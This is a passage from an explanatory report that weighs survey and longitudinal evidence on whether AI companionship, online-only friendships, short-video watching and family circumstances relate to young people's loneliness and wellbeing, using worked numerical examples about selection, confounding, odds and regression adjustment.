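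AI may have added to loneliness since, but the gap between users and non-users roughly limits how much. If a third of young people have used AI for companionship, the loneliness rate is 10 points higher among users than non-users, and AI caused the whole gap, then AI raised the overall rate by about 3 points. The effect could be larger if AI also made non-users lonelier, for example because a friend who talks to a chatbot every evening stopped calling them.

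### Three explanations for the gap

Lonely people may seek out AI, an explanation called selection. A survey by Alison Lee of The Rithm Project provides some evidence for it. KRDO reports that nearly every respondent described a specific crisis or break with someone that led them to AI. One young woman hadn't been asked to her school's Homecoming dance and wanted to know whether she was unlovable. Another had fought with her best friend and didn't want to tell anyone who might take sides.

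In these stories, the trouble clearly came before the chatbot. But people tend to remember a dramatic moment and forget a habit that grew out of boredom, so crises may be less typical than the stories suggest. A crisis can also pass without leading to lasting loneliness. The young woman who fell out with her best friend may have made up with her within a week, and a survey the next month would then have counted her as an AI user who isn't lonely.

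AI may also make people lonelier, most obviously by taking up time they would have spent with friends. This effect could grow, because people who keep declining invitations eventually get fewer of them.

Or something else may lead to both loneliness and AI use, such as having no trusted adult outside the family, like a teacher or coach. Gault reports that this stood out among the characteristics of young people who had no close friends of any kind, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences, including the relationship with a parent or caregiver. A teenager with no such adult might be lonelier, and might also take his problems to a chatbot because he has nobody else to ask. The finding is about friendlessness, though, so its connection to AI is a guess.

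Depression could also explain the link between loneliness and AI companionship. In the eight-country study, lonely people had almost three times the odds of meeting the screening criteria for depression. A depressed student who can't face going out may become lonely and may also find typing to a chatbot easier than talking to her roommate.

A single circumstance of this kind would have to strongly affect both loneliness and AI use to produce a large gap. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people have no trusted adult, and that half of them are lonely and half use AI for company. Of the other 700, 20 percent are lonely and 25 percent use AI for company. Suppose also that within each group users and non-users are equally lonely. Overall, 34 percent of users would be lonely, compared with 27 percent of non-users, even though AI has no effect on loneliness in this example. Even this 7-point gap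 depends on assuming that lacking a trusted adult more than doubles the rate of loneliness and doubles the use of AI. Several circumstances together could produce a larger gap.

### Why a single survey cannot tell them apart

Selection can produce a larger gap more easily. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely and 26 percent of the others use AI for company. That makes 150 + 182 = 332 users, or about 33 percent of the group. Of these users, 150 (45 percent) are lonely, compared with 150 of the 668 non-users (22 percent). Loneliness is twice as common among users in this example, even though AI hasn't changed anyone's loneliness.

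The same numbers could come about in other ways. Perhaps only 225 people were lonely at first, and they were no more likely than anyone else to try AI. About 75 of the 332 users would then have already been lonely, and AI would have made another 75 lonely. Or perhaps 350 people were lonely at first, and 200 of them turned to AI, along with 132 people who weren't lonely. The conversations would then have relieved the loneliness of 50 of the 200.

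| What AI did | Lonely before AI | Lonely now | Users who are lonely now | Non-users who are lonely now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nobody's loneliness | 300 | 300 | 45% | 22% |
| Made 75 users lonely | 225 | 300 | 45% | 22% |
| Relieved 50 users of loneliness | 350 | 300 | 45% | 22% |

A survey taken once can measure only the last three columns, which are identical in every row, so it can't even show whether AI has done more harm than good. If AI companionship had never existed, the number of lonely people would be the same in the first case, 75 lower in the second and 50 higher in the third.

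A larger sample wouldn't show whether loneliness or AI use came first. Finding that the heaviest users are the loneliest wouldn't show this either, because loneliness might lead people to use AI more. Adjustment can help account for other circumstances, such as whether young people have trusted adults, but it can't establish which came first.

### What each explanation predicts over time

Researchers can learn more by following the same people for months or years. If the only explanation is that lonely people seek out AI for company, they become lonely before they start using it, and afterwards they do no worse than equally lonely people who never started. If AI causes loneliness, users become lonelier than similar non-users only after they start, and the difference should shrink if they stop. If something else causes both, such as a move to a new town, loneliness and AI use both rise after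 the move, and giving up AI does not change how lonely people feel.

The comparison with equally lonely people matters because people tend to start confiding in chatbots when they are especially lonely. Someone who starts at her loneliest will probably feel better a month later whatever she does. A researcher who compared only her loneliness before and after would conclude that the chatbot had helped.

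For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. People who felt less connected on a broader measure of social connection later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict how connected they felt afterwards.

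There was some evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots and some that chatbots add to loneliness, but the evidence for the second depended on the measure. One possible reason is that an answer about feeling isolated can change within weeks, while a person's sense of having people to rely on changes slowly. Chatbots might then make people feel isolated more often without weakening their friendships, at least within a year. The result for the single question may also have been partly luck, since one answer is a noisier measure than several. Dunn, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, called it intuitive that lonelier people turn to AI and more surprising that doing so might make them lonelier. If both are true, a small initial difference in loneliness could grow over time.

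Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured general wellbeing, which includes more than loneliness. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. More intensive use at the follow-up was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing. This pattern is consistent with chatbot use replacing time with other people.

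The evidence for substitution is weaker than it sounds. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so that part of the analysis, like any single survey, can't show that chatbot use reduced time with people. For example, a user whose friends had moved away during the year would have spent less time with people and more with Character.AI. The effect of chatbot use on wellbeing through time with people was also tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing for each standard deviation of chatbot use. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ.) On a wellbeing score with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be about a third of a point. Once the researchers accounted for initial wellbeing and later chatbot use, heavier use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year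 later.

An average can also hide differences between users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. AI may be worse for such people, as the headline suggests, but someone with few friends and a problem to talk about is likely to have low wellbeing anyway.

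Even studies that follow people for a year can't rule out every other cause, since something unmeasured may have changed in their lives at the same time. Randomised experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who stops using AI. Zhao and colleagues, for example, had some ChatGPT users stop for two weeks.

### What young people do when they feel lonely

Gault reports that six in ten young people in the Gallup survey often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely. The question is about what people do when they are already lonely, so the loneliness comes before the scrolling, at least in that moment. Asking how often people talk to a chatbot when they feel lonely would give a fairly direct measure of selection, in which lonely people turn to AI. The scrolling result means selection is probably common, since a lonely teenager usually already has a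 phone in hand, with the chatbot on it.

Scrolling is a more common response to loneliness than spending time with people in person, but the researchers found "nearly identical levels of perceived helpfulness" for the two. Gault's conclusion that scrolling dispels loneliness almost as well as seeing a friend goes too far, partly because people rated only the methods they use. Those who find that scrolling makes them feel worse have presumably often given it up, so their ratings are not included. People may also expect less of scrolling because it takes no planning and nobody can turn them down. A little relief may be enough for them to call it helpful, while they would expect more from an evening with friends that took days to arrange.

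The larger problem is that something can relieve loneliness without bringing lasting benefit. A funny video can distract a lonely person from what is missing in her friendships, but it doesn't change them. Meeting a friend may feel no better at the time, especially if the conversation is awkward, but it makes another meeting more likely. Someone with a toothache might likewise rate a painkiller above a visit to the dentist because the painkiller brings more relief that evening.

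AI companionship could work in the same way. Lila Metko, summarising a recent study for the newsletter BrainPost, concluded that AI may be good for someone who needs an immediate lift in mood, but that human relationships do more to reduce loneliness in the long run. So a user's honest report that a chatbot helped may be poor evidence of how lonely they will be next year.

Relief from loneliness can still help. A lot of loneliness passes without treatment, and a student in her first week at a new school may only need to get through the week. Calming down at night might also make it easier for her to speak to a classmate the next morning. Relief becomes a problem when it removes her reason to speak to the classmate.

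Wellbeing data give some reason for concern about scrolling. The World Happiness Report (2026) found that browsing for fun and using social media were associated with people rating their lives lower, while using the internet to communicate was associated with higher life satisfaction. But six in ten young people scroll when they are lonely, so some of that pattern must come from unhappy people picking up their phones.

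## In-person and online-only friendships

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab asked about three kinds of close friendship. In-person friends meet face to face. Other friends got to know each other in person but now keep in touch mostly online, as often happens when one of them moves away. Online-only friends know each other entirely through the internet.

One person can have all three kinds of friendship. Most of the 37 percent with a close online-only friend are also among the 93 percent with a close in-person friend. Only 4 percent have close digital friendships but no in-person friend, and that figure presumably covers both online-only friendships and those that have moved online. Press accounts give no separate figure for friendships that have moved online.

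The 4 percent whose only close friendships are digital make up more than half of the roughly 7 percent of young people who lack a close in-person friend. The remaining 3 percent or so have no close friend of any kind. In a sample of 15,925, the two groups would be about 640 and 480 people, though medians don't add up exactly.

### How young people rated their friends

Forty-one percent of in-person friendships were rated high quality, compared with 26 percent of online-only ones. The researchers also used medium and low categories, but press accounts don't give the questions or the cut-offs.

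The Lab's 2025 survey of American teenagers, *Where Teens Find Belonging*, for example, measured this with five statements about online friends, including that they care about the respondent's feelings and help with practical problems. To sort people into levels, researchers combine each person's answers into a score and choose a cut-off for the high level. A stricter cut-off could easily lower a figure of 41 percent to 25 percent. The gap between the two kinds of friendship is therefore more informative than either percentage, provided that the questions and cut-offs were the same for both. Even identical questions can favour in-person friends, because online-only friends can't help with some practical problems, such as needing a lift home.

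The 26 percent is presumably a share of the people who have an online-only friend. If it were a share of everyone, about 70 percent of people with such a friend would have rated the friendship high, far more than for in-person friends. On the more likely reading, about 10 percent of all young people have an online-only friendship they rate high, and about 38 percent have an in-person friendship they rate high. Most of that difference arises because many more people have an in-person friend.

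More than half of the young people with a close in-person friend rated the friendship medium or low.

### Friendship and wellbeing

*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* reports that young people with medium- or high-quality in-person friendships rated their lives higher on a ladder from 0 to 10. Having an online-only friend wasn't associated with a comparable improvement once the researchers accounted for other kinds of friendship.

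The researchers also found that a good in-person friendship roughly doubles the odds of being in the group with the highest wellbeing. Odds compare the number of people in a group with the number outside it, so doubling the odds less than doubles the share of people in the group. If 20 of every 100 young people without a good in-person friendship are in the top group, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Those with such a friendship would then have odds of 0.5, which puts about 33 of every 100 in the top group, an increase of two thirds.

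| Share in the top group without a good in-person friendship | Odds | Doubled odds | Share with a good in-person friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 89% |

Doubling the odds turns a share *p* into 2*p* / (1 + *p*). Describing this as "twice as likely" is nearly right when few people are in the top group but badly wrong when many are. For example, a share of 80 percent can't double, and doubling its odds raises it only to about 89 percent.

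Cheerful people form good friendships more easily, so some of the wellbeing probably came before the friendship, though the word "doubles" implies that the friendship produced it.

College students who spent more hours with friends, in student organisations and at cultural events tended to report greater wellbeing, according to Prichard's *Spending in‑person time with friends is the biggest predictor* (2026). Exercise, sleep and avoiding alcohol were less closely connected with wellbeing.

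### Friendship and loneliness

Young people with better in-person friendships are lonely less often. Gault quotes the researchers as writing that for online-only friendships, "no comparable difference appears" between levels of quality. Век describes the online pattern as present but much weaker. Gault's paraphrase that online friendships have the same effect on loneliness regardless of quality goes too far, because the survey didn't measure effects.

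A small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of a difference in loneliness between respondents who rate their online-only friendships high and those who rate them low. If 37 percent of respondents have an online-only friend and 26 percent of those rate the friendship high, the high group has about 1,500 people. If the low group is about the same size, the survey would probably have detected a difference of more than about 4 points.

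One plausible explanation is that nearly all these people also have in-person friends. A boy who eats lunch with good friends every day may not be lonely even if he hardly knows the people he plays games with online. But if his school friends ignore him, a kind online friend may not make up for it.

Selection could also hide a real benefit of online friendships. Lonely people may put more effort into an online friend, so the people with the best online friendships might have started out lonelier. If 40 percent of them were lonely at first and the friendship reduced this to 30 percent, they would look no better off in a single survey than people with mediocre online friendships, 30 percent of whom had been lonely all along. With in-person friends, selection probably works in the opposite direction. Loneliness can make it harder to start a conversation at school, so the people with good in-person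 friends may have been less lonely from the start.

The survey also found that loneliness was more common among young people who often communicate online with strangers or online-only friends than among those who often communicate online with in-person friends or family. This suggests that who they talk to matters more than whether they talk through a screen. But the finding, as Gault quotes it, groups strangers with online-only friends, even though shouting at a stranger in an online football game is very different from telling a friend of three years about a bad day.

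### Who has online-only friends

The averages mostly describe people who also have friends nearby, so they don't show that online-only friendship is worthless. For someone without friends nearby, such as the only gay student in a small school, the realistic alternative to an online friend may be no close friend at all.

To help find out whether online-only friendships reduce loneliness, researchers could compare the roughly 640 survey respondents whose only close friendships are digital with the 480 or so who have no close friends. The comparison could detect a difference in loneliness of more than about 6 points across the whole sample, but not within a single country, which would have only about 40 people in the first group and 30 in the second. Press accounts don't report this comparison. It wouldn't prove that the friendships helped, since people who can make a friend online probably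 differ from those who can't, but it would be much more relevant than the average for all respondents.

People who may have fewer peers nearby are more likely to have made a friend online. In *Younger and LGBTQ Adults in the U.S. Stand Out for Finding Friendship*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, McClain (2026) reports that 45 percent of LGBTQ adults in the United States have a friend they first met online, compared with 22 percent of other adults. The figure was 24 percent for all adults and 43 percent for those aged 18 to 29. If LGBTQ adults are younger on average, age explains part of the 23-point gap, but probably not all of it.

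Such differences can make online friendship look worse than it is. A gay teenager may be lonely because his classmates avoid him, and may have online friends for the same reason. His loneliness would then be little evidence of how those friends affect him. Gault's listed adjustments for a related analysis of people with no close friends include gender and age but not sexual orientation.

In the Lab's 2025 survey, 57 percent of American boys had close friends they had never met in person, compared with 43 percent of girls, and the boys were slightly less lonely. If the researchers hadn't taken gender into account, online-only friendship would have looked somewhat better in the United States, whereas some other differences of this sort make it look worse.

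The definition of an online-only friend also affects the ratings. McClain found that most Americans with friends they first met online have since met them in person. Once two people from a gaming group start meeting at weekends, they presumably count as in-person friends in the Gallup survey. The closest online friends may be the most likely to meet. For example, if 40 of 100 friendships that begin online become very good, and 20 of those lead to a meeting, only 20 of the remaining 80 online-only friendships are very good. The share has dropped from 40 to 25 percent, although no friendship got worse. It is unclear how much of the real gap in ratings comes from this effect, but it must happen to some extent. In the 2025 survey, 35 percent of teenagers said they frequently met in person with someone they had first met on social media.

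### Belonging online and offline

For its 2025 belonging survey, the Digital Wellness Lab kept the answers of 1,598 Americans aged 13 to 17. It disqualified another 597, more than a quarter of everyone who answered, for failing questions designed to catch careless answers.

Half of the teenagers had close friends they knew from online spaces and had never met in person. About two thirds agreed that they had online friends who cared about their feelings, and about as many agreed that they had online friends who gave good advice. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Key Insights from Our Pulse Survey*, a summary of the results, states that 67 percent of those with online-only friends considered them as important as their in-person friends. That would be about a third of all the teenagers surveyed.

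These answers seem much more positive than the 26 percent in the Gallup survey, but the two surveys cover different ages and countries. It is also easier to agree that a friend cares than to rate a friendship high for support and closeness, since a friend can matter a lot to someone and still provide only moderate support.

The Lab also tested whether teenagers with little support offline find belonging online instead. The quarter who felt least connected to their friends felt less belonging online than the most connected quarter on all five kinds of platform, from video games to messaging apps. On a five-point scale, the least connected averaged between 2.7 and 3.4, depending on the platform, and the most connected averaged between about 3.7 and 4.1. The pattern was similar when teenagers were grouped by how much they felt they belonged at school. When they were grouped by family support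 or a general sense of belonging, those in the middle tended to feel the most belonging online, but those with the least support or belonging still tended to feel the least.

The Lab concluded that this counts against the idea that teenagers make up online for what they lack offline. It does show that those with the least support don't usually succeed in doing so, but they may still try. The quarter with the weakest general sense of belonging often had more contact with online friends than the quarter with the strongest, who had more contact with close friends from their offline lives. The Lab suggests that the least supported teenagers may badly want connection online but lack the friend groups that would help them find it. A teenager who spends hours in a group chat and still feels like an outsider there is trying to compensate, without much success.

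Part of the pattern may come from how people answer questionnaires. Someone who feels unwanted everywhere tends to rate school, friends and every app on her phone low, even if one of the apps helps her. More than half of the teenagers said they feel like an outsider around other people, and 70 percent said they have a sense of belonging, so feeling like an outsider is common even among those with support.

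The White Hatter's *Digitally Connected but Lonely?* (2026) describes a different pattern in a report by the Child Mind Institute, an American children's mental health nonprofit. In that report, lonely teenagers and their less lonely peers had nearly identical levels of digital connection. The two findings may be compatible, since a lonely teenager can be in touch with as many people online as anyone else and still feel less at home among them. Neither finding suggests that online contact alone is enough to end loneliness. But 72 percent of the teenagers in the Child Mind Institute report said that doing things together online helped them feel connected, which suggests that online company has some value.

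What young people do online probably affects how connected they feel. In the Lab's survey, 77 percent felt connected to others when they used messaging or video chat, compared with 56 percent for video-sharing sites such as YouTube. Messaging is also an easy way to talk to friends from school, so the higher figure may be due as much to those friendships as to the technology.

### Wanting more time in person

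Among young people with close online friends, 68 percent want more time with friends in person, so most of them don't seem to have gone online to avoid meeting people. Distance, bus fares, homework and strict parents are more ordinary reasons for not seeing friends as much as they would like.

The 68 percent figure would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for young people without online friends. If 68 percent of them also want more time in person, the wish is unrelated to having online friends. If only 50 percent do, people with online friends may be missing something. Because people with online-only friends are also more likely to use AI for companionship, many AI users probably want more time in person too, which would mean that they still want company but don't have enough of it.

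Young people can want more time with friends in person without wanting less time with their online friends. For example, a girl in Poland whose best friend lives in Brazil may want to see that friend in person.

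## Family, safety and digital habits

Young people's ratings of their lives were more closely associated with their circumstances at home than with most of their digital habits. The strongest associations were with living comfortably on the household's money, always feeling safe at home, and having a good relationship with a parent or other main carer. Young people with all three rated their lives an average of 3.4 points higher on the ten-point scale than those with the opposite on all three, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate*. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for other differences between respondents, which Век says included their digital habits.

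### The 3.4-point comparison

A gap of 3.4 points is very large, such as the difference between life ratings of 7.5 and 4.1, but it compares young people in the best circumstances with those in the worst. Most are somewhere in between. For example, a girl may feel safe at home every day and get on well with her father while the family worries about the rent.

We also can't infer from the gap what would happen if one condition changed. Suppose comfortable finances go with 1.3 more points, safety with 1.2 and a good relationship with a carer with 0.9, which add up to 3.4. A family that went from struggling to comfortable would then gain only the 1.3 points, and only if money caused all of that difference. Press accounts give only the total, so the real split could be quite different. The conditions also affect each other. A father who finds work may argue less with his son, so the son could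 gain from both the income and the better relationship.

The question about money covered how well respondents felt their household was coping, not only its income. This is sensible, since many 15-year-olds don't know what their parents earn. But a teenager who is unhappy for some other reason may take a gloomier view of the family's finances and of her parents. Part of the 3.4 points could therefore come from respondents' moods on the day they answered.

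An earlier Gallup survey supports the same conclusion. Gallup's *Social Network*, a page collecting its research on the subject, states that strong bonds between parents and teenagers have a greater impact on teenagers' mental health than social media use does. For the same reasons, "impact" is a strong word for a survey result.

### How researchers adjust an association

The simplest way to adjust an association is to compare people who are alike in some other respect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 720 often watch short videos. The table shows the group's average life evaluations, with the number of people in brackets.

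| Household finances | Often watch short videos | Don't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 7.0 (380) | 7.2 (220) | 0.2 |
| Struggling | 5.5 (340) | 5.7 (60) | 0.2 |
| Everyone | 6.3 (720) | 6.9 (280) | 0.6 |

In this example, frequent viewers of short videos rate their lives 0.6 points lower overall. Among people with similar finances, the gap (the adjusted association) is only 0.2 points. The rest of the raw gap arises because young people from struggling households watch more short videos and also rate their lives lower.

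This method breaks down when there are many differences to account for. Sorting respondents by 16 countries, two genders, eight ages, three kinds of area and three levels of household finances would produce 2,304 groups, with an average of about seven people in each. Researchers therefore usually use regression. A computer assigns a number of points to each characteristic and predicts each person's life evaluation by adding up the points that apply:

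predicted life evaluation = starting value + points for finances + points for safety + points for the relationship with a carer + points for everything else measured.

Fitting the equation sets the points so that the predictions are as close as possible to the real answers. The points for short videos are then the expected difference between two people who are the same on everything else in the equation.

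The 3.4 points are probably a sum of this kind, though press accounts don't describe the calculation. If so, the figure could be calculated even if few people gave the worst answer on all three conditions. If 10 percent of respondents were struggling for money, 5 percent never felt safe at home and 10 percent had a bad relationship with their carer, and these problems were unrelated, only about eight people in the whole survey would have all three. Such problems tend to occur together, so the real number is surely higher. But even ten times as many would be only five people per country, and the estimate for the worst-off would depend heavily on the assumption that the points simply add up.

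Adjustment can't account for anything the survey didn't ask about, and it only partly accounts for things the survey measured roughly. For example, "struggling" covers both families that go without holidays and families that go without meals, so a comparison within that category still mixes the two.

Adjustment can also remove part of the effect a study is trying to measure. Suppose a boy watches videos until two every morning, his mother keeps taking his phone away, and the conflict has damaged their relationship and made him unhappy. A regression that adjusts for that relationship will attribute his unhappiness to it and very little to the videos. The claim that family matters more than phones may therefore understate the harm phones do, since some of it may happen within the family. Conversely, a boy who hates being at home may watch videos to shut out the noise, and an estimate that adjusts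 for his viewing could then understate how much his home matters.

Home life could also help explain why young people who use AI for companionship are lonelier. A teenager who doesn't feel safe at home may be lonely because she never invites anyone over, and may talk to a chatbot because she can do so silently behind a closed door. Comparing AI users with other young people whose safety at home, finances and relationship with a carer are similar would show how much of the loneliness gap remains. The survey collected all the data needed for this comparison, but press accounts don't report the result.

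### Short videos and other online activities

Watching short videos was the only online activity associated with lower life evaluations after adjustment, and 72 percent of young people do it often or very often. Watching longer videos had no such association, so screen time alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Press accounts don't report how much lower frequent viewers rated their lives, and the difference could be tiny. If life evaluations have a standard deviation of about 2 points, a sample of this size could detect a difference of less than 0.1 points between frequent viewers and everyone else. Век describes the associations with digital habits as generally weaker than those with family life.

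A small difference can still matter when a habit is this common. Suppose that 70 percent of young people often watched short videos and that this lowered their ratings by 0.2 points, while 5 percent never felt safe at home and that lowered theirs by 1.1 points. Short videos would then lower the average rating by 0.14 points, compared with about 0.06 for unsafe homes. Unsafe homes would still be the more urgent problem because they would harm each affected person much more.

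Short videos may not lower anyone's rating, though, since many young people scroll when they are already lonely. Short videos suit that mood better than a long film because they require no concentration and the next one starts by itself. That could explain the difference between short and long videos even if neither is harmful.

Getting tasks done, dealing with everyday matters, buying and selling, and making and posting content were also associated with slightly higher life evaluations. This may be because these activities have a purpose beyond passing the time, or perhaps because people who are doing well have more to organise. Communicating with other people online had no noticeable association with life evaluations. This is a little surprising, because the World Happiness Report linked using the internet for communication to higher life satisfaction. If the Gallup researchers controlled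 for the quality of friendships, they may have hidden a benefit of messaging, since it may help mainly by improving friendships.

Family circumstances may also change how much digital habits matter. Gracia, Fernandez-Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Problematic social media use and adolescent wellbeing*, found that problematic use was associated with lower life evaluations and more psychological complaints in all 43 countries they examined. Overall, the association was stronger among adolescents from poorer backgrounds. A simple regression misses this because it estimates a single association between short videos and the outcome for all households. A small average difference could combine almost no difference among better-off teenagers with a considerable one among poor teenagers.

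### Digital attachment

The researchers measured digital attachment by combining how long people spend on their most-used platform, how much they go online in bed at night, and how often they feel lost without their phone.

Young people with very high digital attachment were about twice as likely to report marked loneliness as those with low attachment (42 percent against 20). The gap was even wider for symptoms of moderate or severe anxiety or depression (51 percent against 23). These symptom figures come from a screening questionnaire, which can't establish that someone has an illness, and a clinical interview would probably lead to a diagnosis for only some of the 51 percent.

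Nearly a quarter of the low-attachment group also had symptoms. Some of the association between attachment and symptoms may come from how attachment is measured. Anxious and depressed people often sleep badly, and someone lying awake at night is likely to reach for the phone, which would raise their attachment score. Feeling lost without a phone is also close to being anxious. Of the measure's three components, time on the most-used platform overlaps least with the symptoms, but someone who spends three hours on one app scores higher on it than someone who spends an hour on each of five.

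Studies that follow the same people over time can help show the order of events. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents. Compulsive social media use and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, but the study found no similar cycle for anxiety. If that holds more widely, the 51 percent combines two quite different groups. Cutting back on phone use might help depressed teenagers break the cycle, but the link between phone use and anxiety may have some other explanation.

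The published description doesn't limit digital attachment to social media, so chatting with a bot in bed every night could raise a respondent's score. It would be useful to know whether people who use AI for companionship are more digitally attached than others, and whether they are still lonelier than others who are equally attached.

### Trusted adults outside the family

The lack of a trusted adult outside the family stood out among the roughly 3 percent of young people with no close friend of any kind. Gault quotes the researchers as saying this association "remains substantial" after accounting for country, gender, age, how urban the area was and the quality of the relationship with a parent or carer.

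The last item on that list is the most informative. The association remains among young people with similar relationships at home, so it can't be fully explained by bad relationships at home making some teenagers wary of adults and classmates alike. Shyness, which isn't on the list, could explain it, because a shy boy may confide in neither his coach nor his teammates. Friends and trusted adults may also tend to come from the same places. A girl who joins a theatre group meets a dozen people her own age and the woman who runs it. The survey also found that weekly in-person group activities were associated with higher wellbeing, which fits this explanation.

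Most young people without a trusted adult probably have a close friend. Suppose 30 percent of all respondents have no trusted adult, and 60 percent of friendless respondents have none. Nearly 4,800 respondents would then lack a trusted adult, including about 290 of the 480 or so who are friendless. Only about 6 percent of those without a trusted adult would be friendless, compared with 2 percent of those with one.

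Gault concludes from this analysis that material conditions shape friendships more than access to a chatbot does. That may be true, but the passage he quotes doesn't establish it. A trusted teacher isn't a material condition, and the passage includes no comparison with chatbots.

Having a trusted adult outside the family and feeling safe walking alone after dark were also associated with higher life evaluations among respondents overall. Teenagers who are afraid to walk home from a friend's house after dark may see less of that friend, regardless of how they use their phones.

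### What the researchers recommend

According to Век, the researchers advise considering more than screen time when judging how technology affects young people. Other factors include the quality of their communication, whether they have friends, family support, and opportunities to meet people face to face. The advice leaves parents and governments to decide what to do.

The New York staff report discusses the findings alongside the state's law on phones in schools, which requires schools to restrict smartphones for the whole school day, including lunch. The survey didn't test such rules, so it can't show whether they work. A ban at lunch might well get students talking to each other, but it wouldn't stop them from having their phones in bed at night, which the researchers counted as part of digital attachment.

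### Gallup's October 2026 report on social media

A month earlier, Gallup had published its *State of the World's Emotional Health* report with the World Health Summit, an international health conference. That report covered adults and focused on social media. It was the second in its series, although Gallup has tracked emotions such as worry, stress, sadness and enjoyment around the world for two decades (Gallup, 2026).

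The NonProfit Times' *World Health Summit Data Shows Social Media’s Impact On Wellbeing* (2026) reports that social media use was modestly associated with several favourable outcomes. El Plural's *¿Las redes sociales nos hacen infelices?* (2026) reports that using it for more than two hours a day was associated with more negative emotions, and that disconnecting did not guarantee feeling better. According to النبأ's *الحالة النفسية للعالم في 2026*, moderate users did somewhat better than both heavy and light users, with differences by age, health, social support and country.

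Light users may do worse for reasons that have little to do with social media. In poor countries, adults who rarely use it may not be able to afford a decent phone, while in rich ones they may be ill or have few people to keep in touch with. Using social media for an hour a day wouldn't cure an illness, and heavy users who cut back to an hour wouldn't gain the health and friends that moderate users have, which is one reason to doubt that disconnecting would be enough.

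The pattern looks less favourable to social media among adolescents. The World Happiness Report found that life satisfaction was highest at low rates of use, based on data from PISA, the international study of 15-year-old students. This may conflict with the October findings less than it seems to, because an hour a day could count as low use in one study and moderate use in the other. Age could also matter, since a grandmother who mainly looks at pictures of her grandchildren uses social media quite differently from a 15-year-old who compares herself with her classmates.

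Total hours also don't show how people spend them. In the November survey, watching short videos was associated with lower life evaluations, while communicating with others made no noticeable difference. A study that asked only about time could not distinguish between two people who each spend three hours a day on the same app, one mostly watching videos and the other mostly writing to friends.

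## What other surveys find

In other surveys, the share of people who use AI for companionship ranges from 12 percent to more than a third. Most of the spread seems to come from what researchers counted. In two of the surveys, the same people answered several questions about AI and feelings, and the percentages differed widely from question to question.

### American students and teenagers

The lowest figure comes from the Jed Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students in 21 American schools and school districts enrolled in its programs. Twelve percent used AI for friendship or companionship. Nearly a third used it for advice on relationships or problems, and 57 percent used it when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed.

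Schools that join a mental health program aren't typical. Some may have joined because many of their students were struggling, which could raise the figures. But these schools may also have more counsellors, which could lower the figures by giving students with problems somebody else to ask.

In November 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 a narrower question, whether they had used a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 19.2 percent had, according to Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI for mental health* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the sample was nationally representative and that the National Institute of Mental Health, a US government agency, funded the survey.

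Common Sense Media, which campaigns for safer media for children, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025. AccuTrain's *How Schools Can Reduce Risks of AI “Companions” Harming Student Mental Health* reports that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and more than half used one at least a few times a month. One third had used one for "social interaction and relationships", which included friendship, emotional support, romance, role-playing and conversation practice, so that third could include teenagers who had only rehearsed a job interview.

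The 72 percent probably includes many teenagers who had used only general chatbots. People also use these as companions, as the researchers noted in WCCB Charlotte's *Teens say they are turning to AI for friendship*. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed American teenagers for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025 and found that the most common use of chatbots was searching for information, which 57 percent had done. It seems unlikely that more teenagers had tried a companion app than had used a chatbot to look something up.

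Common Sense Media (2026) published a census of media use in October, based on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. It was the first edition to cover AI. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of 9-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026) reports that 67 percent of the whole age range had tried a chatbot, based on a question Common Sense Media asked between 18 and 26 March 2026.

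Neither of these figures measures AI companionship, because both include children who have only asked ChatGPT how big a blue whale's heart is.

Briefly's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* reports on a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, in which 42 percent of high school students said they or someone they knew had used AI for companionship. The survey covered 1,000 students, according to Futurism. This figure is even easier to misread, because it includes students who only knew someone else who had used AI this way. If 10 percent of students had done so, and each student answered for themselves and four friends, the chance that none of the five had would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so 41 percent of students would answer yes. The true personal rate could be higher than 10 percent, because friends often have similar habits and don't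 always tell each other about them. But it must be well below 42 percent unless hardly any students know about anyone's use but their own.

### Adults and other countries

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) covers American adults. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users between 18 and 22 May 2026, and the researchers kept 4,031 of them to match the population on gender, age, race and education. Twenty-seven percent counted as "AI companion users".

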